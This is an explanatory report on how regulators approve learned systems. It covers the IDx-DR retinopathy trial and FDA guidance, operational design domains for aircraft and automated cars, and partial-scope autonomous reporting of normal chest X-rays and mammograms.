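|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

### Whether the device met its goals

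A performance goal is a numerical threshold, fixed before a clinical study, that a device must beat to pass. In the IDx-DR trial, the investigators had to rule out statistically a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. These thresholds are easily confused with the better-known figures of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which were the alternative hypotheses the investigators used to plan the trial. In its decision summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, the FDA calls these higher figures the performance thresholds.

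| | Value to rule out | Stated threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The results come from a statistical model that corrected the specificity for the change in recruitment. The raw figures were 87.4% (173 of 198) and 89.5% (556 of 621).

The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above both thresholds. The interval for sensitivity lies above 75% but begins below 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device exceeded its sensitivity endpoint of 85%. The best estimate did, but the trial does not establish with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. It does establish that the sensitivity is well above 75%, the threshold the test required.

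Most of the cases the device missed were less severe. It detected all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It also detected 16 of the 19 people (84%) whose retinal scans showed swelling at the centre. With so few cases, the confidence interval for that figure runs from 60% to 97%.

In a separate study of the device's consistency, three operators using two cameras took ten sets of images of each of 24 participants. Excluding any sets that produced no result, the device gave the same result every time for 23 participants. For the other, one result in ten differed.

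A doctor who receives a positive result also needs to know what share of positive results are correct. In the trial it was 73%, or 173 of 238. Unlike sensitivity, this share depends directly on how common the disease is. In a practice where only 10% of patients had more than mild retinopathy, the share would be about 51% at the same sensitivity and specificity, so almost half of the referrals would be false alarms. Manufacturers who put this number on a label therefore need to describe the patients it comes from.

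### The patients without a result

The sensitivity and specificity figures for IDx-DR exclude the 33 participants whose images it rejected, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If those ten count as misses, the sensitivity falls to 83.2%, or 173 of 208. Under the label, doctors should retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If practices referred all 33, the effective sensitivity would rise to 88.0%, but the specificity would fall to 86.3% because 23 people with mild or no retinopathy would also be referred. The safety of the device thus depends in part on what the practice does when the software gives no result.

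Abràmoff and colleagues also made a worst-case calculation for the 40 participants without a full expert grading, assuming that the device was wrong about every one of them. The sensitivity was then 80.7% and the specificity 89.8%, still above the values that the trial had to rule out. (One passage of the FDA's summary counts 38 rejected and 35 ungraded participants, while another agrees with the paper's 33 and 40.)

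Participants without a usable result differed systematically from those in the analysis. Of the 120 whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, 35 (29%) had no usable result, compared with 5% of the other 772. Black participants made up 28% of those in the analysis and 47% of those left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The paper does not break down the two groups of missing results by race, so the cause could lie with either camera or with the expert grading.

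Among the participants with results, the investigators found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity or practice on sensitivity. This is reassuring but weak evidence that sensitivity is similar across groups, because some of the groups were small. If the 231 Black participants had retinopathy at the same rate as everyone else, about 56 of them had it, and a measured sensitivity of 87% in a group of that size would have a confidence interval from roughly 76% to 94%. The 12 Asian participants were far too few to estimate sensitivity for that group.

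### The FDA's decision and the special controls

The FDA granted the De Novo request on 11 April 2018, three months after IDx submitted it. According to the summary on Innolitics, the agency regarded missed cases as the main risk. It judged this risk acceptable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings can still find it, and because patients should still see an eye specialist for other conditions. A false alarm sends a patient to an examination that the standard of care already recommends every year.

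This reasoning depends on the use. The same sensitivity might be unacceptable for a disease that kills within days. The reasoning also relies on patients returning for further screening, although the device was developed because attendance at eye examinations was poor.

The decision created a new class of device, and the FDA attached special controls, which are requirements for every device in the class. The manufacturer must:

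- document the software and its algorithms, analyse the hazards, and specify what the camera must deliver;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals;
- measure how much the results vary between users and between cameras;
- train users to take good images, and test whether the training works;
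- write a protocol stating which later changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- put on the label the performance for each output, the patients and setting of the clinical study, and warnings about the device's limits.

These controls require later manufacturers to measure performance but set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The figures of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity applied to one trial. For later devices, the required performance comes from comparison with a predicate device. IDx-DR can now serve as the predicate, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains.

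The controls seem to have had an effect. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists AEYE-DS, a rival device that the agency found substantially equivalent in November 2022. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of it in more than 1,200 patients. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), Digital Diagnostics tested its own newer system, which uses a cheaper handheld camera, at eight primary care practices in 2023, and the FDA advised on the study's design. A 510(k) clearance can therefore be based on good clinical evidence when the rules for the class require it.

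### The January 2025 draft guidance

Most AI devices belong to classes that did not begin with such a trial. The FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025 would bring them closer to the same standard. It recommends evidence for AI devices on all three routes, although a manufacturer could use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA wants manufacturers to set the validation study plan and success criteria in advance, and to justify the criteria clinically. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should compare a confidence limit, rather than the best estimate, with the performance goal. By this rule, IDx-DR would pass on sensitivity with a goal of 75% and fail with a goal of 85%, so the result depends on the choice of goal as well as the method. If a doctor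 makes the final decision, the FDA may also expect a study that compares doctors with and without the device.

The draft addresses uneven performance, which the FDA considers especially likely in AI devices. A model may, for example, learn to associate a disease with a demographic group only because that group had more cases in the training data. Under the draft, manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, and where relevant by the user's skill. A device that performs badly in a subgroup may be unsafe for those patients, and the FDA may narrow its intended use.

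Under the draft, a study needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers". A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still publish a subgroup estimate too uncertain to reveal a serious weakness.

To measure uncertainty, the FDA recommends confidence intervals for every performance figure and, where feasible, repeated measurements of the same patients by different users and devices. If a study includes several images of one patient, the analysis must allow for their similarity, or the intervals will be too narrow.

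To show how image filters can affect measured accuracy, the FDA imagines two phone-based devices that detect skin disease using the same diagnostic model. Device A rejects many more images as poor quality than device B does. Device A will probably appear more accurate, because some of the images it rejects are of good quality but hard to diagnose. Manufacturers should therefore report how many cases the filter removes and repeat the analysis assuming the model would have failed on all of them. Under that assumption, the sensitivity of IDx-DR is 83.2%.

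The label should explain how the device uses AI, what data the developers used, how well it performs overall and in important subgroups, and what its known limitations are. For instance, a doctor who receives a diagnosis of a rare form of a disease from the device would want to know if the training data included only a few patients with that form. The FDA also suggests a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. But it cautions that when a device poses a significant risk to a group of patients, disclosing the risk may not be enough to control it, so honest labelling may not make a device that performs unevenly acceptable.

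The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the agency's lower-priority list. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of FDA's device centre, said that staff were going through the comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved the final version to its top priorities on 1 October and aims to publish it within 12 months.

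### How manufacturers have tested cleared devices

Several research groups have examined the public evidence, and it is generally much thinner than the evidence for IDx-DR. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public decision summaries for the AI devices that it authorised between 1995 and July 2023:

| Information in the public summary | Devices (of 691) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
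| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Location of study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Separate results by sex, age, race or another group | 60 | 8.7% |
| Use of prospective data | 53 | 7.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of participants | 31 | 4.5% |

Where the summaries gave the details, the median study had 300 participants, and the median number of sites was four.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) extended the search to December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, which accounts for 78% of the devices, they found registered trials for 3 of 1,059. Nine of the 34 trials reported any results by subgroup.

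Published studies are not much better at reporting performance by subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77, or 14%, reported both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's performance in that group. Yet 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, which means many investigators had the data for a subgroup analysis but did not publish one.

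These numbers have limitations. A 510(k) summary has to explain why the FDA found a device equivalent, but it may omit tests that the agency saw. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight was deficient. They also found trials through links in FDA summaries, so they could have missed trials that the summaries did not mention. The lists of devices include whole scanners with some AI inside, for which sensitivity to a disease may not be a meaningful measure. The summaries can also be vague. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), which used a language model to extract validation details from them, reports that even human readers agreed with one another only 91% of the time.

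The finding about patient outcomes relies on a stricter standard than the FDA's. IDx-DR would not meet it either, since its trial measured whether the device recognised retinopathy, not whether fewer people went blind. The lack of public results by subgroup for most devices is more relevant to uneven performance. The case for accepting known error rates assumes that doctors can use such results to decide which patients a device suits, but they cannot when the results are unpublished, even if the FDA received them.

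Reporting has improved in some respects but not others. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of the devices from 2021 onwards had summaries that included a demographic bias assessment, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. The share with published test data rose from 1.6% to 28.4%. But the share with a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, and prospective studies did not become more common relative to retrospective ones.

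Business groups argue that stricter requirements can also harm patients. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for views on how to evaluate devices with generative AI before and after sale (FDA, 2026). In response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The comments concern generative AI and do not answer the surveys directly, but the concern about delay applies to any device that would find disease in people who otherwise go unexamined.

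Not every device needs a prospective trial. The FDA adjusts the evidence it requires to the device's risk, and stored images can be an efficient way to test software that only reads images. They are less informative about a device whose accuracy depends on who takes the pictures. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, compared with about 87% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's more demanding reference standard, but also to its use of images taken by newly trained staff and a less selective sample of patients. A label based on the laboratory test would have led doctors to expect the device to miss 3 of every 100 cases, when it missed about 13 of every 100 in the trial.

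## Performance envelopes: approval for stated operating conditions

A performance envelope restricts a system to certain operating conditions, such as particular weather, speeds and lighting. The regulator approves the system for conditions where its promised performance is good enough and bars it elsewhere. The intended use of a medical device similarly restricts it to certain patients and settings.

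### The case for approving a system only where it works

Aircraft have long been approved this way. Certification is a yes-or-no decision, but approval applies only within stated operating conditions. Each aircraft type has a flight envelope, which *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes as specifying, at a minimum, the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft must operate properly. Other limits cover weight, crosswind and ice. An airliner is not considered defective because it cannot stay in the air at 60 knots, and aviation authorities certify light aircraft that must keep out of icing conditions.

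This practice seems well suited to learned systems with uneven performance. Suppose a pedestrian detector often fails in fog. If approval has to cover all weather, the regulator must either reject a system that would help on most days or accept one that is dangerous on a few. With an envelope, the regulator can approve the detector for clear weather and require it to be switched off in fog. Operators learn when they can rely on it, and testers need evidence only for the approved conditions. The developer can later collect more images of fog, retrain the model and apply for a wider envelope.

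Approval for stated operating conditions depends on a good description of those conditions and on a person or runtime monitor to detect when the system leaves them.

### Parameters and ranges

Engineers record the operating conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), a term that comes from the car industry. Carmakers use it for the whole vehicle, whereas EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and keeps "ODD" for the learned component inside it (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

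The first step is to choose parameters. Kaakai and colleagues sort them into environmental parameters, such as air temperature, rain or image brightness; operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch; and system health parameters, which determine whether the component must still work after, say, a sensor failure. Each parameter then gets a range of permitted values.

Their example is a learned component for takeoff, with a domain from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers find too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, and another function has to handle the airports below it. The upper speed limit may also be wrong. Heavy aircraft such as freighters often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the product is unsuitable for them or somebody has missed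 a requirement that will be discovered in service.

Werner and colleagues propose writing the domain as a table, adapted from an international standard for cars. An illustrative version for the takeoff component could look like this, with the speed and altitude ranges from Kaakai and colleagues and the rest invented:

| Attribute | Status | Value | Distribution | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
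| Speed | Included | Mach 0 to 0.4 | From recorded takeoffs | Airspeed sensor |
| Altitude | Included | 0 to 15,000 ft | Mostly below 2,000 ft | Altimeter |
| Air temperature | Included | −30 to 45 °C | By airport and season | Temperature probe |
| Falling snow | Excluded | Any | None | Weather report |

In this format, "included" means that the system works at every listed value in combination with every included value of the other attributes. "Excluded" means that operators must not use the system in that condition, or must switch it off. If an attribute does not appear, the developer is assuming that it has no effect. The example has no row for dust on the runway, so a developer who submitted it would be asserting that dust makes no difference. Werner and colleagues require developers to check such assumptions.

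### Correlations and probabilities

A domain needs rules that link its parameters, as well as a range for each one, because real conditions rarely include every combination the ranges allow. In the takeoff example, the ranges include a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet, which Kaakai and colleagues rule out because no runway exists at that height. Other combinations are possible but unsafe, or safe only under further conditions. For instance, the speed at which an aircraft lands depends on the weather and visibility.

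The description of operating conditions also needs to include the probability of each condition. Without these probabilities, two competent testers can report different accuracies for the same system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, 86% on 100 of cats and 900 of dogs, and 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats.

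For a realistic domain, nobody can write down the probability of every combination. The paper's weather model has seven factors: season, time of day, temperature, precipitation, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. With only four values each, they would give 16,384 combinations. The proposed method avoids this as follows:

1. Engineers divide each factor into classes, such as clear, dusty, very dusty and foggy for visibility.
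2. They look up how often each class occurs on its own, for example from weather records.
3. They add rules for the dependencies. Some are strict: it does not snow when the temperature is warm or hot. Others are tendencies, such as a temperature that peaks around midday, or fog that is likelier in the morning and evening.
4. For each tendency, they state how loosely it holds, so that the model still allows occasional fog at noon.
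5. An algorithm computes probabilities for the combinations that match the individual frequencies and follow the rules as closely as possible.

The rules affect which conditions get tested. If it snows 5% of the time, never in warm weather, and is warm half of the time, a model that treated snow and warmth as independent would put half of the snow in warm weather. Testers who sampled from it would run 2.5% of their tests in conditions that never occur, and would test snow in cold weather half as often as they should.

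Once the model exists, testers can draw random test conditions from it. They can also reweight the results of older tests that used the wrong proportions, provided those tests covered every condition that matters.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts often do not know the dependencies in advance, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore build the domain from records of past operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitudes and climb rates, becomes the centre of a small bell-shaped region. A new state gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more recorded states are nearby and the closer they are. The state belongs to the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. Engineers use held-back records to set the threshold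 so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal operation, such as 10%. If they know of states outside the domain, they shrink the neighbouring regions until those states score close to zero.

The team tried this on two early versions of a collision avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 recorded states for the version that advises on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the one that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. They already knew each system's intended domain, so they checked the result on a million further points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were in the intended domain. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method accepted only 59% of the intended domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of it.

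This is a cautious error, and simpler methods make worse ones. In another test, the team removed a region from the vertical data and checked which methods still treated it as part of the domain. The tightest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly included 55% of the points in the gap. The new method included 4%, and about 0.6% once it had examples from the gap marked as outside.

However, a data-derived domain shows where a system has operated, not where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions stay inside the domain if they appear in the records, and they present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and to a separate demonstration of safety.

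### The assume-guarantee contract

Performance comes into the approval through an assume-guarantee contract, a way of stating requirements that Burton applies to machine learning. The assumptions A describe acceptable inputs, and the guarantees G describe acceptable outputs. If M(x) is the model's output for input x, the contract is

for every input x: if A(x) holds, then G(x, M(x)) holds.

When an input breaks the assumptions, the model can give any output without violating the contract, so something else must protect people in those conditions.

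No one can prove such a contract for every image that a camera might record. Burton therefore gives a version with probabilities:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ c,

where c is the lowest acceptable probability. The guarantee can be more demanding than a simple count of errors. It can limit how many errors occur in a row, for instance, or require that they spread evenly over different classes of input.

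When a system fails its contract, the developer can improve the model or narrow the assumptions. Burton expects that many applications will need some narrowing before a convincing safety argument is possible. But a developer who narrows the assumptions far enough can always satisfy the contract. A system approved only for empty roads at noon in June could meet a very strict contract and be almost useless. A regulator therefore needs to know both how well the system performs within the assumptions and how much of the intended use they cover.

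### Excluding fog: a worked example

Take a camera system with a target of at most 2 wrong outputs in 10,000, and suppose that its performance depends on visibility:

| Condition | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Haze | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Fog | 1% | 5 in 100 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| All conditions | 100% | | 6.8 in 10,000 |

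The total is more than three times the target, so the system fails. Fog makes up 1% of use and causes almost three quarters of the errors. To pass with fog included, the developer would have to cut the failure probability in fog from 5 in 100 to 2 in 1,000, a 25-fold improvement.

If the approval excludes fog, the remaining contributions are 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 in 10,000 of all use. Clear weather and haze make up 99% of use, so the failure probability within the approved conditions is

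1.8 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.8 in 10,000,

and the system passes. In the terms of the contract, A is "the weather is clear or hazy", G is "the output is right", and c is 0.9998.

The stated conditions exclude 1% of use, which is a small share overall but is unevenly spread. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours, and in a foggy valley many of them may fall on November mornings, when people are driving to work. Overall safety also depends on who or what takes over in those hours.

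The approval is still based on an average over clear weather and haze. In haze alone, the system errs in 1 case in 1,000, which is five times the target. If haze rose from about 9% to more than 11% of the approved use, the system would miss its target again. A full performance envelope avoids this by giving each condition its own guaranteed error rate, 1 in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 1,000 in haze. A regulator can then decide whether the rate in haze is acceptable. If not, the approval covers only clear weather, and the system loses 10% of its use instead of 1%.

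### How automated driving rules apply the idea

Road vehicle regulators already approve automated systems for stated conditions. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. A manufacturer submits a representative vehicle for testing, and an authority that finds the requirements met approves the whole vehicle type. The regulation itself sets much of the operational design domain:

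- **Road.** The driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.
- **Top speed.** The original text allowed up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.
- **Speed in current conditions.** The system must choose a lower maximum when the surroundings or the state of its sensors require it.
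- **Events that end automated driving.** These may include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load that falls from a lorry and an approaching emergency vehicle. The system then asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean coming to a stop.

Under the rule about current conditions, the permitted speed can fall with the distance at which the sensors reliably recognise an obstacle, so fog need not rule out driving altogether. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, which the regulation uses to define an imminent collision, a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 28 metres from 60 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. A system that reliably recognises obstacles 60 metres ahead in haze could therefore be safe at the lower speed.

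Within these limits, the regulation's general requirements describe performance in words. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A "competent and careful" human driver serves as a benchmark for recognising collisions. The requirements do not specify separate failure probabilities for dry roads and rain, so the regulation sets the boundary of a performance envelope but gives no figures for performance within it.

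Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Three years later, it approved a version for up to 95 km/h, which at the higher speeds must stay in the right-hand lane and follow another vehicle. The vehicle ahead presumably helps because it will usually reach an obstacle first. Mercedes-Benz accepted these conditions although the regulation permits a wider envelope. Supporters of envelopes hope approvals will expand in this way, with new conditions attached to a wider range of speeds.

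On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved rules for automated driving in general. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, including for simulations, a data recorder and continuous monitoring after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The proposal reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

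The package consists of two instruments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that take part in the first must put it into effect through their own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Under the second, which was not yet in force in early December 2026, participating countries recognise each other's approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. This matches the date of January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), although UN News had expected the rules to apply within about a month.

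Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In automated driving generally, each function has its own domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page defines the domain as the conditions under which a "feature" is designed to operate, so a car could have one domain for motorways and another for parking. The domain also distinguishes automation from assistance. According to a UN text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without the driver. An assistance system needs the driver to keep supervising. The definition works like an assume-guarantee contract, in which the assumption is that the car is inside its domain and the guarantee is that it can handle whatever can reasonably be expected there.

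### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Critics of envelopes object that the conditions that are easy to write down may not be the ones that cause errors. Engineers understand why an aircraft stalls, so they can draw the boundary of its flight envelope. But a learned model may fail because of a pattern of shadows, an unusual coat or a combination of colours that no list of weather conditions includes. For example, an envelope defined by lighting and camera angle would have missed the gap in the facial emotion system whose training data had not been supplemented with images of people with head coverings.

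Averages can hide such a cause even in the best part of the envelope. In the worked example, the system errs in 1 in 10,000 clear-weather cases. Suppose all of these errors occur when a low sun shines straight into the camera, which happens in 0.1% of clear-weather cases. The system then errs in 1 in 10 of those low-sun cases. Someone who drives west every evening would meet this condition far more often than the average driver, in weather for which the regulator has approved the system.

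Kaakai and colleagues describe the same problem for aircraft. In their takeoff example, the domain covers speed and altitude but omits air temperature. In warmer air, the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number, so the model can receive a normal-looking number that is wrong for the situation. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, it could respond as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225, which is also inside the written domain. A monitor that checks the listed parameters might never detect the error, because engineers who knew how to detect it would have added temperature to the list. Sometimes the model's output is far enough out of range for a simple check to catch, but often it will look plausible.

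Supporters reply that engineers can revise the domain when they find a cause. Tests and data from service reveal missing parameters, and Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to add them or change the ranges. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes that engineers keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. "Clear weather" is then too coarse a class if the system does much worse in low sun. The engineers would split it, measure performance with the sun in front of the camera, and either promise a separate figure for that condition or exclude it.

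This works well for causes common enough to show up in testing, but less well for rare ones. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 100,000 clear images produces about ten errors, which may be too few to reveal a common cause. Each further split also leaves fewer test images per class. According to the paper, engineers with realistic resources can hardly carry out such a refinement systematically, but an approximate model of the conditions is still better than none.

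Deriving the domain from data does not remove the difficulty either, because the method of Christensen and colleagues can use only the parameters someone chose to record. An envelope is therefore most convincing where errors depend on measurable quantities. For example, visibility and speed largely determine the distance at which a car can see and stop. An envelope is less convincing where errors depend on what things look like, and the need to handle appearance is often the reason for using a learned model.

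## Partial scopes: approval for some decisions and not others

A regulator can also let a system make certain decisions and leave the others to a person or an older system. Such a partial scope depends on sorting the reliable decisions from the unreliable ones as cases arrive. This avoids one difficulty with performance envelopes, which is having to list in advance every condition in which the system errs.

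Under an envelope, a hospital might use a chest X-ray system only for adults who can stand during the scan, and the system would report all of their scans. Under a partial scope, the system would examine every patient's scan but could issue only one kind of report, "normal", and a radiologist would read the rest. Staff can check an envelope's conditions before they switch the system on, but with a partial scope they often don't know whether the system or a radiologist will report a scan until the system has examined it.

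### The case for dividing a task

Hospitals already approve doctors for some decisions and not others. A junior doctor may discharge some patients without asking anyone but must consult a senior colleague about others, and is still considered fit to practise. If a system is excellent at half of a task and poor at the other half, a regulator who insists on one verdict for the whole task must either reject it entirely or approve it for the half it does poorly.

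Rejection has a downside where experts are scarce. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and report that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days to be read. If software could safely report the normal scans, radiologists would have more time for patients who may have cancer.

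A partial scope also makes the remaining errors easier to control. A system that may only report "normal" can do direct harm only by clearing an abnormal scan. If it wrongly flags a healthy patient's scan, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened without the system. Developers can therefore accept many false alarms to make misses rare. A system that had to decide every case could not do this, because its false alarms would send healthy people for further tests.

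Keeping a person in charge of every decision is safer in one respect but saves less work. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a programme that began in January 2025 at a clinic in Singapore. Software sorts the clinic's 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month into normal and abnormal, and radiologists report the abnormal ones first. The clinic's doctors may act on a "normal" result before the report arrives, but radiologists still report every scan.

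### Abstention: the share answered and the error rate

Abstention is a system's refusal to answer an input on which it is not confident enough. Along with its output for an input x, the model produces a confidence score s(x), and the developer chooses a threshold t. The system answers if s(x) is at least t and otherwise passes the case on. Two quantities then describe its performance:

coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t)

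error rate among answered cases = P(output wrong and s(x) ≥ t) ÷ P(s(x) ≥ t).

Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve. Raising the threshold never increases the number of cases the system answers, but it reduces the error rate only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat because abstaining would not change the error rate. A model can also be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

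For chest X-rays, s(x) is the system's confidence that a scan is normal. Nash and colleagues report studies in which systems with thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting reached sensitivities above 99% and cleared 28% to 67% of normal scans (their specificity).

How many scans this covers depends on the patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compares two centres. At the first, 69.5% of the radiologists' 19,637 reports were normal, and at the second, 50.6% of 5,467. The table applies a system with 99% sensitivity and 67% specificity to 1,000 scans from the first centre. The strict and loose thresholds are invented, to show the shape of the curve:

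| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans cleared | Abnormal scans among them | Error rate among cleared scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.9% | 40% | 278 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| As published | 99% | 67% | 469 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 571 | 15 | 2.7% |

The loose threshold's error rate of 2.7%, which still looks tolerable, is an average over everything the system answers. This threshold clears about 103 more scans than the published one, and about 12 of those are abnormal, so the system would be wrong on nearly one in eight of the additional decisions. A regulator who wants to approve only reliable decisions should therefore examine the error rate close to the threshold as well as the average.

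The results depend as much on the patients as on the threshold. At the second centre, the same system with the published threshold would clear 344 scans in 1,000, and 1.4% of those would be abnormal, twice the rate at the first centre. If its specificity were 28%, it would clear 147, and 3.4% of those would be abnormal. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can help to choose the threshold.

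### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

According to Nash and colleagues, the company Oxipit received the first CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays with "no abnormality" on its own. A CE mark shows that a product meets EU requirements. The software is in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices. Radiologists still handle the scans it flags as possibly abnormal.

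A single sensitivity figure cannot fully summarise the evidence, partly because studies define "normal" differently. Nash and colleagues describe one study that counted a scan as normal only if it showed no abnormal findings, not even chronic changes, and put scans with minor findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". Under this strict definition, an old, harmless scar makes a scan abnormal, so the system clears fewer scans and some of the abnormalities it misses are harmless. Under a looser definition, it clears more scans, but doctors may disagree about which findings are harmless. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to settle the definition before hospitals use such systems.

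The study designs also differ. Nash and colleagues quote a range of specificities from Plesner and colleagues (2023), who estimated the clinical impact of autonomous reporting, and Sridharan and colleagues (2024), who evaluated a triage system prospectively. Nash and colleagues still rely on these figures in their 2026 review, and they call for prospective tests in every population and setting where the software will be used.

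If a hospital took 100,000 chest X-rays a year with the first centre's mix of patients, the software, at 99% sensitivity and 67% specificity, would report about 47,000 of them, and around 305 of those would be abnormal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the missed findings are and how many a radiologist would also have missed. The double-reading study gives an idea of how much radiologists miss. Its AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 20.1% of scans at one centre and 24.6% at the other. A disagreement can be the software's mistake, so these are not rates of human error, but they make it unsafe to assume a radiologist's report is correct. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should do at least as well as the UK's competency standards require of people who report chest X-rays.

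Even if software has a CE mark, a hospital might not be allowed to use it for autonomous reporting. Nash and colleagues explain that this is illegal in the UK, where medical radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report. Patients may also have a right under data protection law to refuse a fully automated decision. In a survey that the review cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

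Breast screening now has a similar approval. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Every other mammogram goes to at least one radiologist. The mark covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms, so it combines a partial scope with an envelope.

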